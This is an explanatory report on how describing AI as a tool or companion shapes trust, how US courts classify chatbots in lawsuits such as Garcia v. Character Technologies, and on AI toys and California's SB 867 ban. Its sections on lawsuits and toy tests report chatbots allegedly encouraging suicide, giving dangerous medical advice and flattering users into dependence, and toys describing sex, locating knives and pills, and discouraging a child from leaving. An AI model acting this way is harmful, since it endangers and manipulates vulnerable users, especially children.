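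Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes research on *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the work. In one study, 400 people screened venture capital proposals with an AI that the researcher presented as either an analytical tool or a teammate. According to the paper's title, the teammate framing induces loafing. Nosratabadi also examined whether making people accountable for the result could counteract this, which would be more practical for most firms than controlling the words people use for AI.

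Emma Wiles and her colleagues gave 1,261 managers and executives five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. According to the magazine SUCCESS, one group was told that an unnamed AI tool had made the documents, another that a human colleague called Alex had made them, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable.

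Across all these managers, the differences were small. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee monitored the AI teammate's work 16 percent less intensively than the unnamed tool's, and relied more on other people to catch what they missed.

ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) goes too far when it cites this research as showing that calling an AI an employee makes the people around it worse at their jobs. Wiles and her colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't assign managers to companies. Firms that put AI on the organisational chart may also trust it more, use it for different work or hire different managers. The 16 percent figure suggests that the label matters in some workplaces, but it doesn't show which feature of those workplaces is responsible.

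### Human-likeness and perceived risk

For *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people consult a chatbot about investing their savings and then rate the risk of following its recommendation. None of the experiments on wording described so far asked people to rate this kind of risk.

The chatbot had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly or a procedural style. The writing style made the most difference to how human the chatbot seemed. The photo of a person made it seem slightly more human. The name made almost no difference, with averages of 3.86 for David and 3.85 for the code on a seven-point scale.

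None of these features, alone or together, had a significant direct effect on trust. Reani and colleagues therefore looked at how human-like each participant found the chatbot, regardless of version. People who found it more human-like thought it more competent, and people who thought it more competent saw less risk in its advice. But among people who thought it equally competent, those who found it more human-like saw slightly more risk. This last link disappeared in another version of the analysis.

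Reani and colleagues emphasise that human-likeness reduced perceived risk through trust, most strongly among people who said they knew little about finance. Their concern is reasonable, since these people are the least able to spot bad advice. But the simple correlation between human-likeness and perceived risk was slightly positive (0.10), so people who saw the chatbot as more human did not, overall, see its advice as safer.

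The evidence of causation is also weaker than the experiment's size suggests. Reani and colleagues randomly assigned the photo, name and style, but not the impression each person formed. Someone generally at ease with technology might find a chatbot both more human and more competent without either belief causing the other.

In four experiments with 2,702 people, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Calling the AI sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it and care about its treatment, but calling it autonomous did more to make it seem threatening.

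People can come to believe that an AI has feelings without becoming equally afraid of it. Parents who read "AI companion" on a talking toy bear's box might think that the bear understands their child and be no more worried than before. The phrase "acts on its own" might worry them more, even though it doesn't describe the bear's feelings.

### What 12,000 metaphors show about trust

Outside experiments, people choose their own comparisons. *From tools to thieves* collected them by asking a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…". The survey ran from May 2023 to August 2024, with some gaps, and produced 11,790 usable answers. The researchers sorted most of these into 20 groups, some of which appear here, each with one participant's answer.

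| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period | One participant's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No clear change | "a very smart scientific calculator" |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change | "an external brain you can access" |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell | "if google pretended to be a human" |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose | "a good to average personal assistant" |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose | "a professor because it always has the answer" |
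| Friend | 2% | Rose | "a friend you never had, but maybe never wanted" |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change | "basically plagiarism" |

The researchers used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI sound. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. Different people answered each month, so the figures show a change in the population but can't show that any individual changed their mind. Chatbots also changed during those months, so people may have been describing products that talked more like a person.

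Participants then reported how much they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the differences in trust. Adding the group each metaphor belonged to explained another 3 percent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence explained another 6 percent. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more.

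The survey can't show that metaphors change how much people trust AI, although Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* takes its results as evidence that trust can be "metaphorically manipulated". *From tools to thieves* itself warns that its data don't allow conclusions about cause. For example, an illustrator who thinks AI companies copied her drawings may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it, and a new metaphor wouldn't change what she thinks happened to her work.

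Another reason to expect a correlation is that someone who writes that AI is like a wise old friend who gives helpful advice has already said that he trusts it, before reaching the questions about trust. The scores for warmth and competence therefore partly measure the same attitude as those questions.

To help prevent misplaced trust, *From tools to thieves* suggests that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. However, Chen and colleagues found that people trusted LLMs' output more after watching a video that portrayed LLMs as tools than after one that portrayed them as companions. "Tool" may well be the more accurate word, but anyone who wants people to check a chatbot's answers should test how the word affects trust before using it.

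### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how much the researchers changed. Chen and colleagues gave their participants several minutes of argument for seeing LLMs as companions, and Pauketat and colleagues told theirs that an AI could feel. Hou and colleagues changed only individual phrases and kept the content the same.

Some of these results reflect new information as well as framing. Being told that an AI is sentient, for example, would reasonably change how people judge it. Hou and colleagues came closer to changing only the frame, and they found the smallest effects. Advertising, however, usually combines framing with new information. A box that labels a talking bear a companion will probably also say that it listens and remembers, so a parent who thinks the bear has more of a mind may be responding to those claims instead of the label.

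Sample size may account for some of the null results. A simple comparison of two descriptions would need about 800 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the average in Sopory and Dillard's meta-analysis. Chen and colleagues planned their first study to detect a difference more than three times as large. Hou and colleagues had about 350 people for each kind of wording, enough to rule out a large effect on most of their questions. They made their comparison more sensitive by questioning everyone before and after reading, but they accept that they could have missed a small effect, and that small effects might add up with repeated exposure.

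The results also depend on what researchers ask. A person who has just heard that LLMs can be companions has an obvious reason to rate their emotional capacities higher. But when people judge whether a restaurant or its chatbot is to blame for giving the wrong opening hours, they rely on ideas they already had about who should answer for mistakes, which a few verbs in a description are unlikely to change.

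Experience with AI seems to weaken the effect of a description in some cases and strengthen it in others. Among people who had seen Chen and colleagues' companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities straight afterwards put them at 5.83, while those who answered Theta's questions first put them at 5.41. A few minutes with Theta, a flawed system, had apparently undone part of the video's effect. In Wiles's experiment, however, the label mattered more to managers who already worked with AI "employees".

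This may be because the two groups had learned different things. Chen and colleagues' participants had seen what an LLM gets wrong, while Wiles's managers had seen how their companies treat AI, which may have taught them that checking a teammate's work was somebody else's job. If so, a label should influence people most when they have little direct experience of the product, like the students who had never used a digital camera and went by the headline, or when the people around them act as if the label were true. A parent buying her first AI toy has little direct experience of such a product. Her four-year-old may have just as little, and may also be around people who act as if the label were true.

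### Beliefs about minds, judgments of risk and behaviour

People judge separately whether an AI has a mind, how much harm it could do and how carefully to use it, and a description can change one judgment without changing the others. Chen and colleagues' companion video changed beliefs about AI minds but not how often people followed Theta's answers. The articles about AI's dangers made people more pessimistic about society but no more inclined to blame developers. So if a label makes a chatbot seem more human, it doesn't follow that people will also think it more dangerous or use it less carefully.

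The evidence is strongest for beliefs about minds, where Chen and colleagues got the same result in two samples and Pauketat and colleagues found a similar effect with different materials. Evidence on behaviour is weaker, and comes mostly from single sessions in which people answered trivia questions or checked invented documents, with little to lose if they were careless. It also concerns mistakes in information, and none of these experiments tested whether a label affects how much people confide in a chatbot or how long they leave a child alone with one.

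Researchers have paid the least attention to judgments about the risks of particular products. Pauketat and colleagues asked how threatening an AI seemed, Hou and colleagues asked about AI in general, and Reani and colleagues asked about an investment. Participants in these studies did not estimate how likely a product was to injure or distress a user, which is what the safety officer needs to know about the bear. An inexpensive first study could give each of the two fact sheets to several hundred parents, ask them how many children in 100,000 the bear would harm in a year, and then ask whether they would let their own child take it to bed.

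## How courts place a chatbot among products, services and speech

In the experiments, calling an AI a tool or a companion often made little difference, but in court the category can decide a case because it determines which rules apply. If a kettle bursts and burns its owner, she can sue the manufacturer under *strict liability*, which requires her to prove that the kettle was defective but not that the company was careless. If a doctor gives her bad advice, she has to prove that he failed to take reasonable care, because the advice is a service. If she comes to harm after reading a novel and sues in the United States, she will probably lose because the First Amendment protects speech.

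A chatbot resembles a product because a company designs and distributes it, a service because people ask it for advice, and speech because its output is words. These categories overlap, since people can sue manufacturers as well as service providers for carelessness, and a company can raise free speech as a defence to product or service claims.

People who sue over the same chatbot therefore describe it in different ways. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide, put strict product liability first among their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports their argument that ChatGPT was a defective product that didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Another couple sued in October 2026 over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly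 Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing her medication.

Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI calls such disputes "battles of analogies" and gives an example from copyright law. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some defenders instead compared a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps no copy. The companies look like copiers if a judge accepts the collage comparison, but if she accepts the inspector comparison, they may have done nothing that copyright law covers.

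### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest attempt so far to classify a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a May 2025 order by Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to the app's chatbots and died by suicide. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

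The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The order therefore contains no findings about what the app did to Sewell.

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment and argued by comparison. Its motion cited earlier lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote (quoted in Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment*, 2025). The company also compared talking to one of its characters with talking to a software-controlled "non-player character" in a video game and with talking to other people on social media. On this argument, the First Amendment covers Character.AI because it covers games and social media.

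Conway first had to decide whether Character Technologies could argue that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' words. Garcia said it couldn't, because any such right would belong to the users. Conway sided with the company, drawing an analogy to a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller argue for the rights of young men whom state law barred from buying beer. She thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia's suit would restrict what it could distribute to its customers.

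The judge did not readily accept the company's comparisons. She wrote that the question was how Character.AI resembled protected media, and the company had argued only that it did. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue. It protected social media companies' choices about which posts to carry because compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive. The company had not explained why words that an LLM strings together are expressive in either way.

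This is close to Bartha's first requirement, that anyone arguing from an analogy explain how the similarities support the conclusion. The beer analogy met it, because the seller's role as a supplier was the reason the Supreme Court had let it assert its customers' rights. The video game analogy might have met it too, but the company had mostly just listed similarities.

For guidance on AI, Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in a 2024 case about social media. Barrett first imagined a platform whose algorithm removes posts that support a certain position, carrying out a choice a person made. She then imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove anything "hateful" and leave an LLM to work out what that means. In that case, it is less clear that a person has chosen to exclude a message. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example, and wrote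 that she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that it was speech.

Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, overstated the decision when he told Courthouse News that a court had ruled for the first time that AI chat is not speech. The company's spokesperson described it more accurately, saying that the court wasn't ready to rule on all the company's arguments.

### A product in its design but not in its ideas

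The company also argued that strict liability couldn't apply because Character.AI was a service. The legal guide that Florida courts follow gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but no definition, and none of these examples is much help in classifying an app.

Conway reviewed how courts had decided whether things that contain information are products. They had generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, including those in Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product. A person hit by a Lyft driver had sued, claiming the app had distracted the driver, so the claim concerned a fault in the app rather than an idea or message in it.

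Conway divided Garcia's complaints along the same line. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about the design of the app, which didn't confirm users' ages, give them a way to report problems or let them exclude indecent content, and whose characters were programmed with human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

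One app can therefore fall on both sides of the line, depending on the claim, as the talking bear did with choking and distress. This seems sensible, but the line is hard to draw in practice. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design. The human mannerisms are harder to classify because they reach the user as text, including hesitations such as "Uhm", and we call it expression when a novelist gives a character a stammer.

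Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken far enough, this reasoning would turn almost any complaint about what a chatbot said into a complaint about how its maker built it. A trial would have forced the lawyers to separate the two kinds of complaint.

The negligence claim raised the usual question about a service, whether the provider owed the customer a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. A hospital can have a duty to stop a patient from harming himself, but Conway noted that this duty depends on the patient being confined and on staff being able to watch and restrain him. Nobody at Character Technologies had custody of Sewell, so the comparison with a hospital failed.

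Garcia's claim survived on a more general rule. In Florida, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it has a duty to reduce the risk or see that others take precautions. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that rule, without needing to decide what sort of thing a chatbot is.

The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest of the main claims go ahead, but they never reached a jury. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which reviews the court dockets, reports that the parties gave notice of a settlement on 7 January 2026. On 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring it again. The docket doesn't include the settlement terms. Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days before the dismissal, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal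 and operational woes* (2026) mentions the many suits against it.

The settlement left the speech question undecided and doesn't show who would have won. Moen reports that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

### Did the order depart from settled law?

Character Technologies had asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the free speech group FIRE supported the request. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that Conway began by presuming that an LLM's output isn't expressive and never considered the developer as a speaker. According to the brief, developers make expressive decisions when they train and adjust a model to produce the output they want, and the output conveys those decisions to the user.

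FIRE also thinks the order broke with a long tradition of courts giving each new medium as much protection as the printing press. It worries that an early ruling on a new technology can become the default for decades, as happened with an early internet case about America Online.

The law scholar Clay Calvert argued in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that video games were the right comparison, because chatbots also use characters and dialogue to communicate ideas. Barrett was discussing software that sorts or removes posts written by other people, while Character.AI generates new words. Calvert also found it odd that Conway accepted the users' right to receive speech and then questioned whether anyone at the company had made an editorial choice.

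That last objection is serious, but it doesn't settle the matter. A right to receive speech helps the company only if the chatbot's output is speech, and Conway could say that she was asking whether it is. Calvert would reply that words that convey ideas to a reader are speech, whatever produced them.

Other critics look at the consequences. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* repeats the law professor Eugene Volokh's question of whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from producing criticism of its governor. Almost everyone would say no. This is a good argument against a rule that chatbot output is never protected, but a weaker one against Conway. She set no such rule, and a ban on criticising the governor is very different from a suit over missing age checks.

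The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology, blames anthropomorphism. EFF argues that it is tempting to see a chatbot as a thinking, speaking robot, and that judges who do so may overlook the people whose choices shaped its words. Seeming like a person doesn't give a chatbot a person's rights, because courts give those rights to humans, and Conway noted that a chatbot isn't a person under the Bill of Rights. If she also overlooks the developer and the user, she has no one left to treat as the speaker.

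Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes a similar case by comparing a developer's choice of training data, goals and guardrails to a newspaper editor's choice of what to print.

Garcia's lawyers countered that speech requires someone who intends to express something. Conway agreed with the company that the formal test for intent belongs in cases about conduct, such as flag burning, but held that speech must still be expressive. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* quotes the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that when an AI produces text, "no one thereby communicates". The AI's developers weren't trying to say anything in particular, and most of its replies concern subjects they know nothing about. The user isn't the speaker either, because he asked for something new.

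Salib's argument is persuasive when a chatbot gives a reply that nobody at the company foresaw. It is less persuasive when the developer deliberately trained the model to take a particular position, which is the case where the comparison with an editor works best.

Both sides can accept every similarity between a chatbot and a novel and still disagree about which one matters. A novel expresses its author's ideas and also gives ideas to its readers. Courts could protect books, films and games without deciding which of these was the reason, because those works did both. But an LLM can give a reader an idea that no person meant to convey. More comparisons with older media won't settle which reason matters, because in nearly all of them a person wrote the words.

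### Like a search engine or like an author?

The comparison with authors and editors could also deprive a developer of another defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, shields websites from liability for content that other people create, such as users' posts. It protects a search engine that links to a false article, for example, but the article's author can still be sued.

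A chatbot's maker has some claim to Section 230's protection if the chatbot mostly passes on what others have written, as a search engine does, but looks more like an author if the chatbot composes its own text. Ryan Calo, a law professor, takes the second view, and told the Daily Journal that the law "does not apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". A developer that claims the output as its own expression under the First Amendment will find it hard to argue under Section 230 that the words belong to someone else.

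Garcia didn't test this, and Conway's order never mentions Section 230. In January 2024, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) wrote that the law's application to generative AI was still undecided. It discussed a defamation suit by a man named Walters over false statements from ChatGPT, in which OpenAI defended itself on other grounds. OpenAI said that the user who got the statements knew they were false, and that it had warned in its terms that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable". A company that argues this way is asking the court to see its product as a draft that someone has to check, rather than as a search engine or an author.

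Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that a federal court in California applied Section 230 to protect X, formerly Twitter, from a suit over a suspended account, even though X had allegedly let an AI system pick the account. X used the AI to moderate users, not to write content, so the ruling offers little guidance on a chatbot's replies.

The right answer could differ from reply to reply. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word works much like a search engine, while one that consoles a man about his divorce isn't repeating any page. Character.AI's custom characters fall in between. A user supplies a name and a description, but Garcia alleged that the replies depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. A judge could reasonably treat the description as the user's content and the conversation as the company's.

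Claims about design may get around the problem, as they have begun to do in suits against social media companies. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 doesn't protect TikTok from the state's claim that its features are addictive, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In August, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's appeals from rulings that had denied it Section 230 protection. Judge Nguyen wrote in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that the court lacked jurisdiction, so it didn't decide whether the protection applied. If judges treat chatbots the same way, a complaint about missing age checks could go forward even if one about a particular reply could not.

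### The states' suits against OpenAI

The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that Conway's order would encourage lawyers to bring more cases, and warned that early wins might give them false hope. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have followed. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thought others would probably use its complaint as a template.

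On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages but went to separate state courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

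The suits that eight states brought against OpenAI invite comparison with social media. They came two months after Meta settled similar claims about children's safety, for $18 billion according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The states argue that ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of feeling keep people using it and make them dependent, much as they had argued about Meta's apps. That similarity is relevant because it concerns how a company profits from attention. The comparison fits less well when courts ask who wrote the harmful words, since people write the posts on Facebook and an LLM generates ChatGPT's replies.

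Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also compared ChatGPT to a companion, saying that it harms people while "pretending to be their fake friend". *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes her and reports OpenAI's answer that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and that no system can be perfect.

Judges have so far ruled only on procedure in the newer cases. A federal judge let a suit filed in December 2025 over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related one in state court, rejecting OpenAI's argument that the two were too similar (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). In September 2026, another federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). As of 25 October, Moen had found no ruling on the substance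 of any state's suit. Nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions.

A court may return to Conway's questions sooner in a private case, a federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

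The states may avoid much of the argument over categories, because a deception claim depends on what a company said about its chatbot and whether that was true. Conway let Garcia's deception claim proceed on the allegation that characters insisted they were real people, without having to call the app a product. But the states still have to show that "safe" was misleading, and a parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework tool will understand that word differently from one who knows her son talks to it every night.

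## AI toys: when a toy is treated as a companion

Judges have had to classify chatbots one lawsuit at a time, but in September 2026 California enacted a statute that treated toys containing a chatbot as companions and banned their sale. A decade earlier, people argued about talking dolls mostly because the dolls had microphones.

### Two dolls that listened

Mattel released Hello Barbie in 2015. When a child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke, the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a company server. Software there compared the child's words with thousands of lines that writers had prepared, and the doll played the closest match. The doll could also bring up something the child had mentioned weeks before. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mattel withdrew the doll after a public backlash over hacking and privacy.

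Remembering what a child said weeks ago helps a doll seem like a friend. People who thought of Hello Barbie as a recorder saw that memory as a file someone could steal.

My Friend Cayla, another talking doll, answered children's questions through a phone app. Its Bluetooth connection had no password, so a stranger nearby could connect a phone and listen through the doll. In February 2017 Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, banned Cayla under a telecommunications law against listening devices disguised as ordinary objects, and told parents to destroy it.

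A parent might have thought Cayla was safe because it looked like any other doll. The regulator treated that likeness as part of the offence because it hid the microphone. The ban didn't require proof that anyone had listened to a child.

A secure connection would have addressed much of the complaint about Cayla, but a toy that keeps its recordings safe can still upset a child with its replies.

### What testers asked the new toys

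Murray and her colleagues, writing for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, bought four AI toys in 2025 but tested only three because the fourth, a plastic robot, couldn't hold an internet connection. The three were Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio; and Miko 3, a small robot with a screen. Adult researchers talked with them in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five for Grok and Miko 3, while Kumma had no age setting.

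In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence or to refer researchers to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. Kumma also told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Miko 3 told them where to find matches and plastic bags, and Grok told them only where to find plastic bags.

The toys differed more in long conversations. Grok stayed within its limits. Miko 3 usually retained nothing from one prompt to the next, so its conversations were unlikely to drift. Kumma described sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

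Murray and colleagues call these answers a sample because the toys sometimes answered the same question differently. They also accept that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex the way they did. Their tests are good evidence of what a toy can say but can't show how often a child would hear it.

The researchers also tested how each toy responded when they said they had to leave. This test makes sense only for a toy that might act as a companion, so nobody would try it on an ordinary doll. Grok sometimes proposed another game. Miko 3 once replied that it would feel "very sad", and when a researcher said they wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether the manufacturer had intended this.

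The companies had themselves compared the toys to friends. Miko's website described the robot as a "new best friend", and Kumma introduced itself by default as "your best AI friend". But in a poll in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), only 22 percent of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions and 56 percent explicitly did not, while 70 percent considered it very or extremely important that the toys help a child learn. Even so, 49 percent of the 1,004 parents surveyed had bought an AI toy or were considering it, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), and many of them may think of the toy as a teacher.

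Common Sense Media's researchers tested three toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and judged 27 percent of the outputs inappropriate. Only 4 percent of parents whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of outputs and the second is a share of families.

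If 1 percent of a toy's outputs in ordinary play were unsuitable, a child who heard 200 outputs would have about an 87 percent chance of hearing at least one unsuitable remark. So either parents miss most of these remarks or testers' questions draw out far more of them than children's do, and both are probably true to some extent. A third of the parents in the same group weren't sure whether a toy had made such a remark.

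PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and described where to find things like knives in a home. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. But Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that FoloToy had suspended sales after the 2025 tests, and that OpenAI, whose model Kumma used by default, had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies.

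A safety officer who grouped these products as "AI toys" would therefore be averaging very different risks. She would also have to retest Kumma periodically, since the results for a bear of the same name changed greatly within a year.

The older worry about microphones also remains. In the 2026 tests, Curio's rocket and a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever the toys were on. The pet also photographed a researcher while in a mode that the company claims stops it from taking new photographs.

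### Alive, an object or something between

Children may not feel that they have to choose between seeing a talking toy as a thing and seeing it as a companion. In a 2012 study, the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues had 90 children and teenagers spend time with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which a hidden researcher controlled. The session ended when an experimenter put the robot in a closet over its spoken objections. Most participants believed that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings, could be a friend and deserved fair treatment. They also thought it was fine to buy and sell the robot, and that it had no right to vote or be paid.

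These answers don't fit a person or a doll. Kahn's group suggested that children may be forming a new category for such machines, somewhere between living things and objects. A human chose Robovie's words, so it could converse more fluently than other robots of its time. This makes the study more relevant to LLM toys than its date suggests.

Research on current chatbots has produced similar findings. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025, found that children showed "dual consciousness" about chatbots and had contradictory social and moral responses to them. The schoolchildren who called ChatGPT "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial fit this pattern.

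In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three Curio toys. The children tried to work out whether each toy was a peer, an authority or a companion. When a conversation broke down, or a toy seemed too clever for something that looked like a toy, they tested and provoked it, and their play became more adversarial.

It is hard to tell whether a child who provokes a toy is finding out how an object works or teasing it as she would a classmate. The children also belonged to a design group that worked regularly with the researchers, and three of them used AI every day, so they may have been more willing than most to experiment.

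An ordinary doll has whatever character a child gives it. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a system meant to give children some of that control over AI toys by letting them design the characters of talking versions of familiar toys. But the children's choices didn't fully determine how the characters behaved, because an LLM generated the replies.

There is less evidence about the youngest children, though many of these toys are meant for them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, another Curio toy, and interviewed each child and a parent. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that this might simply reflect vivid imaginations.

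Gabbo often responded badly. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it reminded the child to follow "the guidelines provided". It misheard a three-year-old who said "I'm sad", and cheerfully suggested continuing the fun. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present, then changed the subject.

The replies about love and sadness would be poor ones from a companion. The reply about the present shows that Gabbo can also be a poor toy, since a child can easily pretend that an ordinary teddy bear has accepted a present. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) says a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", meaning the child should supply most of the play. By that standard, conversation that made Gabbo a better companion could also make it a worse toy, by leaving less of the play to the child.

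Common Sense Media states that children aged five and under can't reliably distinguish AI from real people. The Cambridge observations are consistent with that, but also with the children pretending. If older children can think of a toy as a machine and a friend at once, there may be no simple answer to the question in the imagined bear's likeness table about whether a child knows the bear's feelings are pretend. Telling a seven-year-old that the bear is only a machine may not protect her from being hurt by it, because she may already know that.

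### What California banned

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or to offer one to retailers. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban starts on 1 January, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), and expires on 1 January 2031.

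Lawmakers added the ban to California's 2025 law on companion chatbots rather than to the state's rules on toxic substances in toys, so a talking bear is now legally a companion chatbot. The chatbot law lets an injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas violating the toxic-substance rules is a crime.

The 2025 law relies mostly on warnings and safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 867* (2026), explains that when operators know a user is a minor, they must tell the user that they are talking to AI and, by default, remind them to take a break at least every three hours. These notices may help a teenager but would mean little to a three-year-old.

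The statute defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and gives "adaptive, human-like responses". It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Because the system only has to be "capable" of meeting those needs, a company can't avoid the definition by advertising its toy bear as a language tutor if the bear can also serve as a friend.

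The law then excludes three kinds of product that might otherwise qualify.

| What the law excludes | Familiar category | What ends the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bots for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help | Clerk or office tool | Any use beyond these |
| Video game characters that talk only about the game | Character in a game | Ability to discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or anything else unrelated to the game |
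| Stand-alone speakers that act as voice assistants | Household appliance | Keeping up a relationship, or producing output likely to stir a user's emotions |

Each exclusion puts a product in a familiar category based on what it does. A kitchen speaker counts as an appliance while it sets timers and plays music. If it stores what a child says about a new baby and asks her about it days later, it may lose the exclusion.

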